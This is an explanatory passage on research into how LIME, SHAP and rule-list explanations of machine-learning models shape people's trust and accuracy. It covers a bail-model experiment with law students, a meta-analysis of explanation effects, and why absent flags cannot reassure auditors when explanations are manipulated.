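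Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation represented, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all. Participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the correct answers. These figures combine people who used SHAP and people who used the additive model, but the SHAP users read their charts less accurately and found the task more demanding.

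Participants with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to put the model into use. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a similar difference among 23 data scientists. Curiosity drove the novices' use of such tools, while efficiency and caution drove the experts'. But one of the people who saw rearranged charts in the survey reported no red flags, despite having used machine learning for four years.

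### A bail model that law students rejected

The charts in the survey were crudely wrong, but Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested explanations designed to be persuasive. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant should influence a bail decision. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often approved prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court.

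The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two approved features. It was a list of if-then rules that people could read directly. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, which were also rule lists. The students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions approved features | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
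|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row represents only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is much too large for that. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but many still trusted the model. Their written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

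An explanation can leave out race and still agree with the model on 98.2% of cases, because other features carry much of the same information. The most misleading explanation agreed with the model almost as often as the one that revealed the problem, so showing these students the agreement rate wouldn't have helped them.

These were global rule lists, so the size of the effect might differ for LIME or SHAP charts. But scaffolded classifiers also keep race out of those charts, which would similarly mislead a reader who judges a model by whether race appears.

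The law students and the graduate students who saw the snow both responded sensibly to the explanations they were shown. The law students thought better of the model than it deserved because their explanations left out what mattered.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Many studies compare people who receive a prediction and an explanation with people who receive no help, so any benefit could come from the prediction alone. A fairer test compares the first group with people who see only the prediction.

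In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles and made both comparisons. Haag measured the effects in standard deviations, which put results from different tasks on one scale.

| Prediction with explanation, compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
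| Prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the first effect would raise accuracy by about 5 points and the second by less than 1.

Even the smaller figure may be too high. Explanations added 0.28 in studies that Haag judged to have a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haag also found no significant difference between attributions and two other kinds of explanation, counterfactuals and similar examples.

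The analysis covers studies in which people use a model's help to make decisions, and it excludes studies in which they had to predict what the model would do. It is therefore better evidence about a loan officer who uses the model every day than about an auditor who must decide whether to approve it.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested Shapley values. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews using five data sets on risks such as fraud and bad credit. In each review, they saw either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in absent features.

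None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible. For conditional values, if analysts were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the data would be compatible with an accuracy of about 73% to 85% with one.

Conditional Shapley values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and values based on counterfactuals raised them by 55%. Marginal values, which Kernel SHAP computes, had no clear effect on accuracy or confidence. The choice of value function can therefore affect people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

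Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a severe risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. A confident analyst may be less likely to look for a mistake. However, the study measured confidence and overall accuracy, and accuracy didn't fall, so the results are a warning sign rather than evidence of the bias itself.

The researchers also checked whether common technical scores for explanations predicted how people would respond. Higher scores didn't go with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to use, went with lower confidence. So developers can't use these scores in place of a test with real users.

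Explanations can help people on particular tasks even when their average effect is small. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which an AI helped people detect deceptive text, and found that all three explanations reliably improved people's accuracy.

However, making explanations more convincing doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only a prediction made more accurate decisions than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation written by a language model, but lower among those who read one designed to persuade.

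### Surrogate processes

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes helping people understand an AI system by giving them a *surrogate process*, a simplified account of how the system produces its result that is distinct from what the system actually does. The term comes from surrogate models such as LIME's.

One system writes spreadsheet code from a plain-language request, but hides the code and shows the user a step-by-step description in ordinary language. If a step is wrong, the user edits the description, and the system writes new code from it. Users in a study found the description helpful for understanding the code and finding errors.

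The description is useful partly because the user can control the system with it. If the bank's chart shows +0.25 for missed payments, changing that number to 0 doesn't change the model. The spreadsheet user who misunderstands a step may also discover the mistake when the new code gives the wrong result, whereas someone who misreads a LIME chart would have to query the model again to find out.

To be useful, a surrogate process has to be accurate enough for what the user does next, but it doesn't have to match every internal step. The user also needs some way to notice when it isn't accurate enough. The same standard helps separate good uses of LIME and SHAP from bad ones.

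### Finding a suspicious feature and ruling one out

Someone looking for faults can tolerate a large gap between the explanation and the model. A developer who sees snow highlighted in an explanation can test whether the classifier relies on snow by giving it pictures of huskies on grass and in snow. If it doesn't, the developer has lost only a little time. The developer can also still find a fault that some explanations miss. If each explanation had an independent 30% chance of revealing the fault, a developer who read ten would have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

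Ruling a feature out is much harder, because people have no reason to check further when an explanation doesn't flag it. Their conclusion depends entirely on assuming that the explanation would have shown the feature if the model used it.

Suppose half the models an auditor examines use race. When suppliers don't try to hide this, explanations flag race for 90% of those models and, by mistake, for 10% of the others. Now suppose suppliers learn to hide it, so that explanations flag only 20% of the models that use race.

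| Explanations | Chance that a flagged model uses race | Chance that an unflagged model uses race |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 10% |
| Manipulated | 67% | 47% |

Before seeing any explanation, the auditor would put the chance at 50%. If the explanations are manipulated, a flag is still a good reason to investigate, but the auditor learns almost nothing from the absence of one.

An explanation with some error can still help people choose between two models if one has a visible fault, as in the newsgroup experiment. If neither explanation reveals a fault, though, the comparison may only show which model's faults are harder to see. Explanations must be much more accurate to help people predict how a model will treat the next applicant, since an additive explanation can be right about one person and wrong about another.

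A person who needs to rule out that a model uses a particular feature should examine that feature directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six students who hadn't taken part in the main experiment explore the bail model with an interactive tool, which could show details such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result is much closer to the 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing it directly than to the 88% who trusted it after seeing the most persuasive explanation.
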